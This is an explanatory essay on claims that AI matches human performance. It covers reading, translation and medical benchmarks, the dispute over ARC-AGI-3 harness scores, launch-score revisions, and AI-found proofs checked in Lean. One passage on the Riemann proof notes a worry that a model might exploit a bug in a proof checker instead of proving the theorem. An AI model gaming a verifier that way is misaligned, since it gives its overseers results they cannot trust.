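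SQuAD's makers responded with a second version, which adds questions that the paragraph doesn't answer. In *Know What You Don't Know* (2018), the best program tested scored 66.3 on F1 and people scored 89.5. A program that left every question unanswered would have scored 48.9. Less than a year later, in March 2019, programs passed the human score, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report*. The 2018 headlines were wrong about what machines could do then, but the machines' weaknesses soon proved temporary. Today's language models handle far longer and more varied texts, and SQuAD is too easy to tell the best of them apart.

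### Translation: who judges, and how much they see

Two months after the SQuAD announcements, Microsoft said it had matched human performance in translating news from Chinese to English. Translation has no answer key, so people both write the translations that the machine has to match and judge both those translations and the machine's.

Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) made the claim in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*. Bilingual crowd workers saw one sentence at a time and rated how well its translation conveyed the Chinese. The researchers defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the ratings of machine and human translations, and their best systems met it. Like Jones and Bergen's criterion for the Turing test, this definition favors the machine when the judges are careless.

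Microsoft published its translations, so other researchers could have them judged again. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018), Läubli, Sennrich and Volk had professional translators choose between the machine's version and the human one. When the translators compared single sentences for accuracy, they preferred the machine in 50% of cases and the human in 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. When they compared whole articles, they preferred the human in 52% and the machine in 37%. They preferred the human version for fluency in both comparisons.

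The verdict changed when judges read whole articles because some errors don't show in a single sentence. Chinese writers often leave out the subject of a sentence when the context makes it clear, and a translator into English has to supply "he", "she" or "the company" from what came before. A system that translates each sentence separately lacks that context and can choose the wrong subject. It may also translate the same name in two different ways.

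*Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) reported another problem with the test. About half of the "Chinese" sentences came from English newspapers, and translators had put them into Chinese for the test. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing and to keep some of the source language's structure, so it is easier for a system to translate back into English. When Toral and colleagues looked only at text that Chinese journalists had written, the human translations were clearly better than the machine's.

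Professional translators agreed with one another more than other bilingual judges did, and were better at telling human from machine translations. Microsoft had used crowd workers as judges, which made parity easier to reach. The human translations also had flaws, including mistranslations that a careful professional would have caught, so matching them was a lower standard than matching the work of good translators.

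Even so, professionals who saw the system's sentences one by one could not reliably call them less accurate than the human translations, which would have been remarkable a few years earlier. The organizers of the field's annual contest have since switched to text in its original language and to judging sentences in context. General-purpose language models now lead that contest, but its organizers subtitled their 2024 report *The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet* (MT is machine translation), and a year later they called for an end to easy test sets.

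### Medicine: doctors without their usual tools

Pranav Rajpurkar, who had led the work on SQuAD, also led CheXNet, a program for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays. Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) claimed "Radiologist-Level Pneumonia Detection" in their paper's title. Andrew Ng, a senior member of the team, went further on Twitter: "We can now diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays better than radiologists."

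Four radiologists at Stanford read 420 X-rays. There was no independent diagnosis to check against, so the researchers scored each reader by agreement with the others. They used F1 again, this time for the X-rays that a reader marked as pneumonia. CheXNet scored 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387. But one of the four scored 0.442, slightly more than the program. Without that doctor, the human average would have been 0.368.

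The radiologists and CheXNet both judged each case from a single frontal X-ray, without a side view, earlier X-rays or information about the patient. This made the comparison fair as a test of reading one image. But radiologists at work can use all of this information, and a fever or a cough matters in diagnosing pneumonia, so the study could not show that CheXNet would diagnose patients better than they do.

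*Artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (2020), a review in the BMJ by Nagendran, Chen and colleagues, examined studies that compared deep learning with doctors on medical images. In the 81 studies that were not randomized trials, the median comparison group had four experts. Only 9 of the 81 were prospective, meaning that the researchers planned the comparison before gathering the cases, and only 6 took place in a real clinic. Even so, 61 of the 81 abstracts described the AI as at least comparable to clinicians, and only 31 called for further prospective studies or trials. The reviewers judged 58 of the 81 studies to be at high risk of bias.

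Microsoft made a more ambitious claim in June 2025. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani et al., 2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into a step-by-step exercise. The system starts with a short description of the patient, asks questions, orders tests at a price and then makes a final diagnosis. This is closer to a doctor's work than the multiple-choice questions that Babylon's chatbot had answered. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, was right about 80% of the time, and the doctors it was compared with were right about 20% of the time. News outlets reported that it was four times as accurate as human doctors.

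The 21 doctors were all experienced generalists. The journal picks these cases because they are rare or confusing, and in practice a generalist would send many of these patients to a specialist. The doctors also had to work without search engines, reference works, colleagues or AI. Microsoft's researchers wanted to measure the doctors' own ability, but they acknowledge that doctors normally use such resources. As on the bar exam, only the people had to do without books. The study didn't measure how much of the 60-point gap would remain if doctors could look things up, or if specialists took the cases in their own fields.

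A fairer comparison also favored the machine. In an expanded version of *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1 on ordinary cases, using the records of real emergency patients at a Boston hospital. The model and two senior doctors suggested diagnoses from the same text at several points in each patient's stay. Other doctors graded the suggestions without knowing who had made them. The model did better than both doctors, especially at the start, when the record contained the least information. But the study used only two doctors for comparison, even fewer than CheXNet's four, and neither could see or talk to the patients.

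### Faults that recur

The most common fault is comparing the machine with too few people. With four radiologists, adding or removing one can change whether the machine or the humans win, and with a single annotator there is no way to measure how much people differ. A large number of test items doesn't solve this. Karpathy labeled 1,500 photos, which was enough to measure his own error fairly well but showed very little about anyone else's.

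Testers also choose people who don't suit the claim. Hurried online workers are a poor baseline for "reads better than you do", and generalists are a poor baseline for cases that specialists handle. The people chosen can also be too skilled. Shankar's five labelers spent months on a task that most people would never attempt, so their results show how well people *can* do it. A program that loses to them may still beat almost everyone else.

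Testing people without their normal tools measures their unaided skill. That can be worth measuring, but a hospital choosing between a program and its doctors needs to know how well the doctors do with their reference works and the patient's history. Giving both sides the same material, as the CheXNet researchers did, makes the comparison equal but doesn't make it realistic. A study can test people under both conditions, as Kang and colleagues did with viewing time, and report two human scores.

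Unequal test items are the hardest fault to notice, because the scores look comparable. On SQuAD, programs had one more acceptable answer to match than people did. Microsoft's image system was tested on 100,000 photos, and Karpathy on a sample of 1,500. In the translation test, half of the sentences were originally written in the language the machine was translating into. Readers can catch such differences only if researchers report them, and a 2025 checklist by Wei and colleagues asks them to do so. How much a fault matters depends on the size of the lead. Correcting any of these faults would erase the 13-question lead on SQuAD, but Gemini-3.8-Flash's 12-point lead over people who could take their time would probably remain after most of the corrections.

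## How much of a score belongs to the model, and how much to the test set-up?

A score always depends on both the model and its set-up, and there is often no single right way to divide the credit between them. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and announced that it had scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test made of small puzzle games. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the test, published both that score and a score of 62.7% for the same model on the same games. The two runs differed mainly in how much of its earlier work the model could draw on at each move.

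### Puzzle games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a set of games released in March 2026, is meant to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a 64 by 64 grid of colored cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to work them out by trying things and watching what changes. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols so that general knowledge would help as little as possible. The games are turn-based, so reflexes don't matter.

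The score depends on how many actions the player needs. For each level, the testers divide a human number of actions, *h*, by the AI's number, *a*, and square the result:

level score = (*h* / *a*)²

If *h* is 10, an AI that needs 20 actions scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. A cap limits the credit for beating the human number. Later levels count more. In a game with five levels, the weights rise from 1 for the first level to 5 for the last. Suppose an AI matches the human number on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth. Its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15, or about 47%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking longer between moves doesn't lower a model's score.

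The human numbers come from members of the public, ten for each game. A game qualified for the test if at least two of the ten finished it. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each one, not that a typical person could solve them all. For each level, *h* is the median among the people who completed it, which leaves out everyone who got stuck. A player who finished every level at that pace would score 100%, but OpenAI estimated from the official game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, an essay from July 2026, claimed that humans "reliably score >90%".

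### What each harness keeps

The foundation at first ruled out harnesses for official scores because it had seen how much a specialized one could distort them. It had hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games and then tested those harnesses on the others. In a variant of one game, a harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. In another game, the same model scored 0% with or without the harness. A score achieved with a harness full of useful strategies partly measures the work of the people who wrote them, so the foundation gave every model the same short prompt and no tools.

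But this bare interface was also a harness, and it put some models at a disadvantage. OpenAI's previous best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8% with it in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives two reasons for the low score. The interface deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind those moves. It also deleted the oldest parts of the game record once the record passed 175,000 characters.

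OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its products. One keeps the model's reasoning from move to move, and the other, called *compaction*, summarizes a long record instead of cutting off the beginning. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3% with the official 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. That comparison was doubtful, because official scores come from a different, "semi-private" set of 55 games that the foundation doesn't publish. The foundation's documents are inconsistent about which set is harder.

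François Chollet, who designed the test, largely accepted OpenAI's argument. The Decoder reported that he objected to harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of it, but not to general settings that any customer can use. He acknowledged that different settings for different companies could make comparisons unfair, but thought this was acceptable if testers clearly reported the settings and the cost.

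By the time Astra came out, the foundation was using two harnesses, which ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes. The *standard harness* is the same for every company's models and carries forward whatever notes the model chooses to keep. The *provider adapter* uses the company's own features, which in OpenAI's case are retained reasoning and compaction. These are some of Astra's results on the semi-private games, with the cost of each run to the nearest $100:

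| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,100 | 98.6%, $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,300 | 98.4%, $18,100 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,700 | 99.9%, $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,100 | 98.4%, $19,300 |

With reasoning turned off, Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter, 34 points more than its best result with the standard harness. Retained reasoning can hardly explain this, because Astra had little or no reasoning to retain. Keeping a better record of the game may have mattered more.

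More reasoning helped a great deal with the standard harness but made almost no difference with the adapter. The adapter made runs cheaper, because a model that solves a game in fewer moves needs fewer calls. On games the model solved with both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens (the chunks of text that models process) and were about 3.7 times as fast.

OpenAI's 99.9% was the highest of the adapter scores. ARC Prize's policy is to run each test only once, so the difference between 99.9% and 98.6% could easily be chance. The difference between the harnesses, 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort, is far too large to be chance.

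### 99.9% against 7.8%

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, said that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". A table further down listed 99.9% for Astra, 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Opus 5 in one row, although only Astra had used the adapter. OpenAI disclosed Astra's use of it in a footnote, saying that its harness "changes two settings to better match real-world performance" and that the changes did not target this test. The footnote did not mention the 62.7% figure, or that the other two models had run without those settings.

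When both models use the standard harness, the scores are 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement in two months. Comparing both with the adapter would require Sol's adapter score on the semi-private games. The closest substitute is its score of 38.3% on the public games.

Even with all four scores, the harness's share of the improvement would depend on which change is counted first. Astra with the adapter scored 92 points more than Sol with the standard harness. Changing the model first, from Sol to Astra, adds 55 points, and then changing the harness adds 37. But suppose the adapter had raised Sol's score on the semi-private games to about 22%, nearly tripling it as it did on the public games. Changing the harness first would then add about 15 points, and changing the model would add 77. The order matters because the adapter adds more points to a strong model's score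 than to a weak one's.

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrected the comparison and admitted that the site's own launch coverage had repeated it without the caveat. Another of its stories, *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*, had reported that Astra reached "human parity" on the test. That phrase came from Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, whom OpenAI quoted in its announcement. The correction's headline overstated the harness's role, since neither run used the adapter and it therefore cannot explain most of the rise from 7.8% to 62.7%.

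The foundation published both scores at launch, so reporters could have avoided the mistake from the start. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, led with the lower score, and the rest of the headline mentioned the nearly perfect score and the adapter behind it. The programmer Simon Willison also gave both scores on his blog, with their costs. The foundation promised to label the two harnesses on its leaderboard from then on. In November, however, ARC Prize's *Results*, a list of models and scores, still showed 99.95% for GPT-6 and 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in one column, without naming the harness for either.

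### Which score is fairer?

The adapter is closer to how people use the model. OpenAI trains its models to work with retained reasoning and runs them that way in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product. Any developer can turn on the same features. The adapter score is therefore more informative for customers, and for safety testers who want to know the most a model can do. The adapter also makes the comparison with people more equal in one respect, because the human players remembered their thoughts from one move to the next.

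With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The comparison leaves out people who failed a level, but the result is still strong because including them would make the human results look worse. The foundation also reported that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking them, which is much closer to learning a game than to trying moves at random.

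The standard harness is better for comparing models. If OpenAI and Google each supply an adapter, a difference between their scores may come from the models or from how each company stores a long record. The standard harness removes that uncertainty, but it may still suit one company's models better than another's. The Decoder described a dispute over whether the foundation had tested Sol through an older OpenAI interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already had. If it had, the official comparison of Sol and Opus 5 was unequal.

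The 62.7% was impressive in itself, and may be higher than the average tester's score if OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the public games is roughly right for the semi-private ones. Other companies soon caught up with Astra's higher figure. In November, the foundation listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had reached 100%.

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

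At the launch briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes him as saying that people would date AGI's creation to about this time, and that "it might be about this model". He left others to decide for themselves, but added, "I think we're there." According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he ended the briefing with the words quoted in that headline.

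Axios attributed the line to OpenAI, but the company's written announcement called Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and did not call it AGI. Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that OpenAI wasn't officially calling Astra AGI, but that its president thought it was. The Next Web later wrote that OpenAI had declared the AGI era "on the strength of" the 99.9%. Brockman did not mention the test in the remarks these outlets quoted.

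Whether Greg Brockman was right that AGI has arrived depends on the definition. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that OpenAI defines AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans. The company's 2018 charter is more concrete, defining it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The ARC Prize Foundation uses the term for a system that can acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently.

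A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not meet any of these definitions, because the test covers one kind of task. When the foundation launched the test, it warned that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and after Astra's result it wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI". It noted that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world, but it did consider Astra a step change in what leading models could do.

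Other evidence from the launch was mixed. Astra had helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, down from the previous best of 240. This is better evidence of broad ability than a puzzle score, because mathematicians had been working on the problem for years. But although Astra had a huge lead on unfamiliar games, it scored only 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. OpenAI's own table listed Sol at 60.9 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.7 on the same index.

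### The scores that changed after launch

OpenAI also revised several other scores in the announcement. It first published the page shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time, withdrew it for reasons it would not disclose, and put it back later that afternoon. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, a report for Fortune, compared archived copies of the page:

| Test | Model | First version | After relaunch | Next day |
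|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, lower is better | GPT-6 Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, lower is better | GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath, hardest tier | Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| FrontierMath, hardest tier | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| OpenAI's test of recent browser vulnerabilities | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% |

Astra's FrontierMath score stayed at 97.6%. Its lead over Fable 5.1 grew from about 10 points to about 20 and then shrank to about 15 because Fable 5.1's score changed. Some changes made Astra compare less favorably with other models. Two of Anthropic's models gained one to two points on a test of medical answers, and Sol's higher score on the vulnerability test made Astra's improvement look smaller.

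A draft that journalists received before the launch put Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score at 98.6%, which matches the foundation's result for maximum effort. The published figure matches the foundation's result for high effort. OpenAI stated on the page that it reported the highest score at any effort, so the change may only have made the number follow that rule.

OpenAI told Forlini that most scores vary by a few points depending on the exact model version, the harness and the run, and that it had made corrections to give its best estimates. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, was not surprised by late changes because developers are often still adjusting all of these before a launch. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy were more suspicious. They described "benchmaxxing", or rerunning a test under different conditions to get a higher score, and noted how quickly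 a company could do it.

The archived pages can't show which explanation is right, because both would produce small changes without a stated reason. For the hallucination test, outsiders could not even judge how much variation to expect, because OpenAI's technical documentation did not give the number of questions, as Reuel and Hardy pointed out. The change in the vulnerability test score is easier to explain. OpenAI later went back to 5.5% and explained in a footnote that Sol had been running into a 300-turn limit, and that it scored 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. Here too, a choice about the set-up changed a model's score by about a factor of two.

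### Two earlier disputes

FrontierMath had already been the subject of a similar dispute. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its reasoning model o3 had solved about 25% of the problems, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch AI, the research group behind the test, tried the public version of o3 after its release in April 2025 and got about 10%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness or more computing time. The two had also used different selections of problems, and the public o3 differed slightly from the December model. Nobody could tell from the two scores how much each difference had contributed to the gap. The 25% was a reasonable sign of where the technology was going, as Astra's 97.6% on the hardest tier later confirmed, but people who used o3 in 2025 had a weaker system than the announcement had suggested.

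The Llama 4 model that Meta used to claim a high ranking was not the one it released. In April 2025, Meta reported the ranking on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Meta mentioned in small print that the entry was an experimental version tuned for conversation. The released version ranked far lower. Developers can run Astra with the settings that produced its 99.9%, but they could not download the version of Llama 4 that people had voted for. Forlini recalls that Meta denied artificially boosting its scores, but that Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later admitted the company had "fudged" them.

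## Which claims held up, and when have reports understated AI?

The human-level claims that have held up best are about mathematics. In 2026, AI systems solved several famous open problems, and computers checked many of the proofs step by step. A few months earlier, an OpenAI executive had announced solutions to ten open problems that people had already solved. When reports understate AI, it is usually because researchers tested an old or cheap model and readers took the result to be about AI in general.

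### Two gold-medal scores

On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for high-school students. Fewer than 9% of contestants reach that level each year, according to *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement*. In a statement that Willison reproduced on his blog, OpenAI said the model had followed the contestants' rules, working in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or the internet and writing its proofs in ordinary language. It solved five of the six problems and earned 35 of 42 points.

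Google DeepMind announced its own result on Monday, 21 July. A version of its Gemini model had solved the same five problems for the same score, as Willison noted in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (2025).

The two gold-medal claims differed in how the proofs were graded. IMO coordinators graded Google DeepMind's proofs by the criteria they use for students and certified the score. OpenAI arranged its own grading, in which three former medalists marked each proof independently and then agreed on the points. TechRepublic's *Did OpenAI Win Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad?* reports that Thang Luong, a researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that OpenAI had not used the IMO's official marking guidelines. Luong worked for a competitor, but the objection to the medal claim was fair, because an official grader might have deducted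 points for gaps that OpenAI's graders accepted.

OpenAI's proofs were easier to check than its claim to a gold medal, because it put them online, where anyone with enough training could look for errors. Members of a mathematics forum were sharing the link within an hour in Jiang's thread *openai claiming gold medal results* (2025).

The companies also disagreed about when to publish. The IMO organizers had asked AI companies to wait until 28 July. OpenAI's Noam Brown replied that OpenAI had waited until after the closing ceremony, as one organizer had requested. Google DeepMind also published before 28 July, though it had reportedly cooperated with the IMO.

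### Ten "unsolved" problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind thousands of questions, which Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects on a website. The Decoder explained that when Bloom marks a problem "open", he means only that he doesn't know of a solution.

In October 2025, OpenAI staff made increasingly strong claims about these problems on X. On 11 October, a researcher joked that GPT-5 had solved a problem by finding that someone had solved it 20 years earlier. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* describes what followed. Mark Sellke, a mathematician, correctly wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then incorrectly wrote that it had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems.

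Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found published papers that solved the problems, and Bloom had not known about them. Weil deleted the post, and the researchers admitted the mistake. The AI critic Gary Marcus quotes the researcher who had made the joke as saying that the exciting part was how well such tools could search existing research.

Some critics drew too strong a conclusion from the blunder. In a Bloomberg column, *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, Olson (2025) took it as a sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligence was "looking ever fuzzier". Less than three months later, a model did solve an open Erdős problem.

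### What AI solved in 2026

Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes two claims by Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, friends in their early twenties who had been giving batches of Erdős problems to chatbots. On Christmas morning 2025, Barreto posted a solution to problem 333 and called it, to the best of their knowledge, the first that a language model had found entirely by itself. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem in 1977. By 4 January, the pair had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier solution.

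Larger results followed. Mathematicians checked many of them with Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of an argument.

| Date in 2026 | Result | Found by | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 4 January | Erdős problem 728, on when certain numbers are divisible by others | GPT-5.2 Pro | Another AI tool, Aristotle, verified the logic |
| 20 May | Counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture of 1946 | An unreleased OpenAI model | Nine mathematicians reviewed it |
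| 8 September | Solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow | OpenAI | Lean |
| October | Faster algorithms for 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths | Claude | Two computer scientists reworked the proof, and Claude verified the main results in Lean |
| 27 October | Faster algorithm for the logic problem 3-SAT | An unreleased Claude model | Lean |
| 20 November | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude | Several independent checkers for Lean proofs |

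The unit distance problem asks how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Tim Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to one of the field's top journals without hesitation, and that "no previous AI-generated proof has come close to that". The Navier–Stokes problem is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million-dollar prize. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, called the solution "an incredible accomplishment to say the least".

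The October results overturned two assumptions in computer science. 3SUM is the problem of determining whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps for a list of *n* numbers, and researchers had assumed that no method could lower the exponent. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP via Triangles in Sparse Lopsided Graphs* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowers it to 1.9992. The paper also lowers the exponent from 3 to 2.9995 for all-pairs shortest paths, the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points in a network.

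These improvements are too small to make anyone's software faster. With a million numbers, going from *n*² to *n*^1.9992 steps saves about 1%, before counting the new method's overhead. The result matters because researchers had used the two assumptions to argue that many other problems had no faster algorithms either.

Alman and Vassilevska Williams, who had tried similar approaches without success, credit Claude with discovering the algorithm, which they then simplified and strengthened. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) appeared the same month. Anthropic published *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) with much less human involvement. It refutes another standard assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The site that hosts it labels it "primarily AI-generated text" and lists human understanding as "some parts".

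### Why a proof needs no human baseline

Unlike a test score, a proof can be judged without knowing how people did or whether a sample of questions was representative. It is correct if every step follows logically from what came before, no matter who wrote it. The harness may affect whether a model finds a proof, but not whether the proof is valid.

The word "open" is the only part of the claim that compares AI with people. Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers in 1859, and mathematicians have failed to prove it since. That record is stronger evidence than any baseline of recruited test takers, but it exists only if the problem really was open. The problems in the October 2025 posts were not, because they already had known solutions. This also made them a case of contamination or of looking up the answer. Lean cannot detect this, because a correct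 proof of a known result passes every check.

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for anyone to read. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day after four checks:

1. The statement was the right one. It was already in Mathlib, a public library of mathematics in Lean, where experts had vetted it.
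2. The code compiled. Dozens of people ran it and got the same output.
3. The code proved that statement. Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with the one in Mathlib.
4. The proof was valid. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

The fourth check also had to deal with possible bugs in the checkers. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models had become very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that people worried a model might exploit one instead of proving the theorem. Breitner had just written a checker that comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false proof, and the communities used it on Alpöge's code.

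Caution was reasonable on the first day, before the certification, when Yates (2026) wrote in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that experts still had to check what the Lean code proved. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) understated the result by keeping the "may" after the certification. Accounts also differed over who deserved the credit. Williams (2026) used the headline *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, while Alpöge wrote of discovering the proof "working with Claude". The Lean checks settle whether the theorem is true, but not how much of the work Alpöge and Claude each did.

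A solved problem shows what is possible but gives little indication of how often a model succeeds, which is useful to know when deciding whether to rely on it. In May 2026, a Google DeepMind team reported that its best agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, or about 2.5%, for a few hundred dollars per problem. An earlier Google DeepMind paper, from January, reported four new solutions separately from nine forgotten ones, a distinction Weil had missed.

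### How far research papers lag behind

Most abilities can't be checked by software the way Lean checks mathematical proofs, so people rely on studies that test models on medical cases, legal questions or programming tasks. These studies take time to publish, and better models come out in the meantime.

Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured the delay in *Frontier Lag*. From OpenAlex, a database of academic papers, they collected 112,303 records from January 2022 to April 2026 that mentioned language models. They used a language model to read the titles and abstracts, and found 18,574 papers that had tested named models on practical tasks. For each paper, they compared the best model tested with the best one publicly available at the time of the test.

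They measured the difference on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model. The scale is set so that GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. The number 150 has no meaning by itself, but the distance between two models does. The researchers could calculate this distance for 12,668 papers, and the median was 10.45 points. These are the distances between some well-known models, with the two medians for comparison:

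| Comparison | Index points |
|---|---|
| **Median paper among those that state their test date** | **3.5** |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 | 7.9 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.9 |
| **Median paper overall** | **10.5** |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 | 12.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus and Claude Opus 4 | 16.3 |

The median paper tested a model 10.45 points behind the best one available at the time, a gap almost as large as the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-3.5's bar exam score would have failed in every state, while GPT-4's would have passed in all of them. The best available models gained about 12.5 points a year, so the median paper was about ten months behind.

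The gap also grew by about 4 points a year. Researchers moved to better models, but only about two-thirds as fast as the best models improved. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was still the most common main model in papers from early 2026. In 810 of the 8,775 papers from 2025, the best model was GPT-3.5 or older, though most of these papers said only "ChatGPT", which was usually counted as GPT-3.5. A later study of 11,628 medical papers, cited by Gringras and Salahshoor, measured the lag by release dates instead and also found it widening.

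### How solid is the 10.45?

The size of the gap depends heavily on when the tests are assumed to have taken place. Only 18.4% of the papers whose full text the researchers could analyze gave a test date. For the rest, the researchers assumed testing took place 180 days before publication. If they assume a full year instead, the median gap falls to 3.83 points, close to the 3.52 points they found in the 746 papers that gave a date and used a model with an index score. Those 746 papers may not be typical, since medical papers were far more likely to give a date than programming papers. Even so, the 10.45-point figure may well overstate how outdated the models were when they were tested.

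But readers see a paper only after it is published. If the researchers assume that undated tests took place on the day of publication, the median gap is 14.84 points. This is closer to how outdated a typical result is when people first read it, and the gap keeps growing as long as they cite it.

A gap does not make a finding false. Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the studies, so they cannot say which results would change with a better model. A model with a higher index score also does not necessarily do better on every task, as GPT-4's results on writing exams showed.

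The audit also did not find that skeptics pick weak models. Its evidence suggests that enthusiasts and skeptics both test old ones. If skeptics picked weaker models, papers with unfavorable findings would have larger gaps than papers with favorable ones. Their gaps were 0.29 points smaller on average, with a 95% interval from 0.79 smaller to 0.20 larger, so the difference was not statistically significant. The labels for favorable and unfavorable findings were less reliable than the researchers had planned, which could hide a small effect.

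### From one small model to "AI cannot do this"

An outdated test misleads people most when researchers generalize from it. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" or language models in general rather than the models studied, and that share has been rising. Abstracts also rarely describe the set-up. Of 1,044 papers on models that can reason before answering, 2.2% stated in the abstract whether reasoning was on. Only 21.2% of such papers stated it even in the full text. The researchers propose a reporting checklist to fix this.

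They also describe a hypothetical study that combines these faults. A team tests GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, on clinical diagnosis, and it does badly. The result could become a headline like this:

| Stage | Wording | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The test | GPT-4o mini, with one plain prompt and no tools or web search, failed at diagnosing written cases | Nothing |
| The methods section | GPT-4o mini failed at diagnosing written cases | The set-up |
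| The abstract | Language models fail at clinical diagnosis | The model and the type of case |
| The news story | AI fails at clinical diagnosis | The kind of AI |
| A later retelling | AI cannot diagnose patients | Any sign that this was one test at one time |

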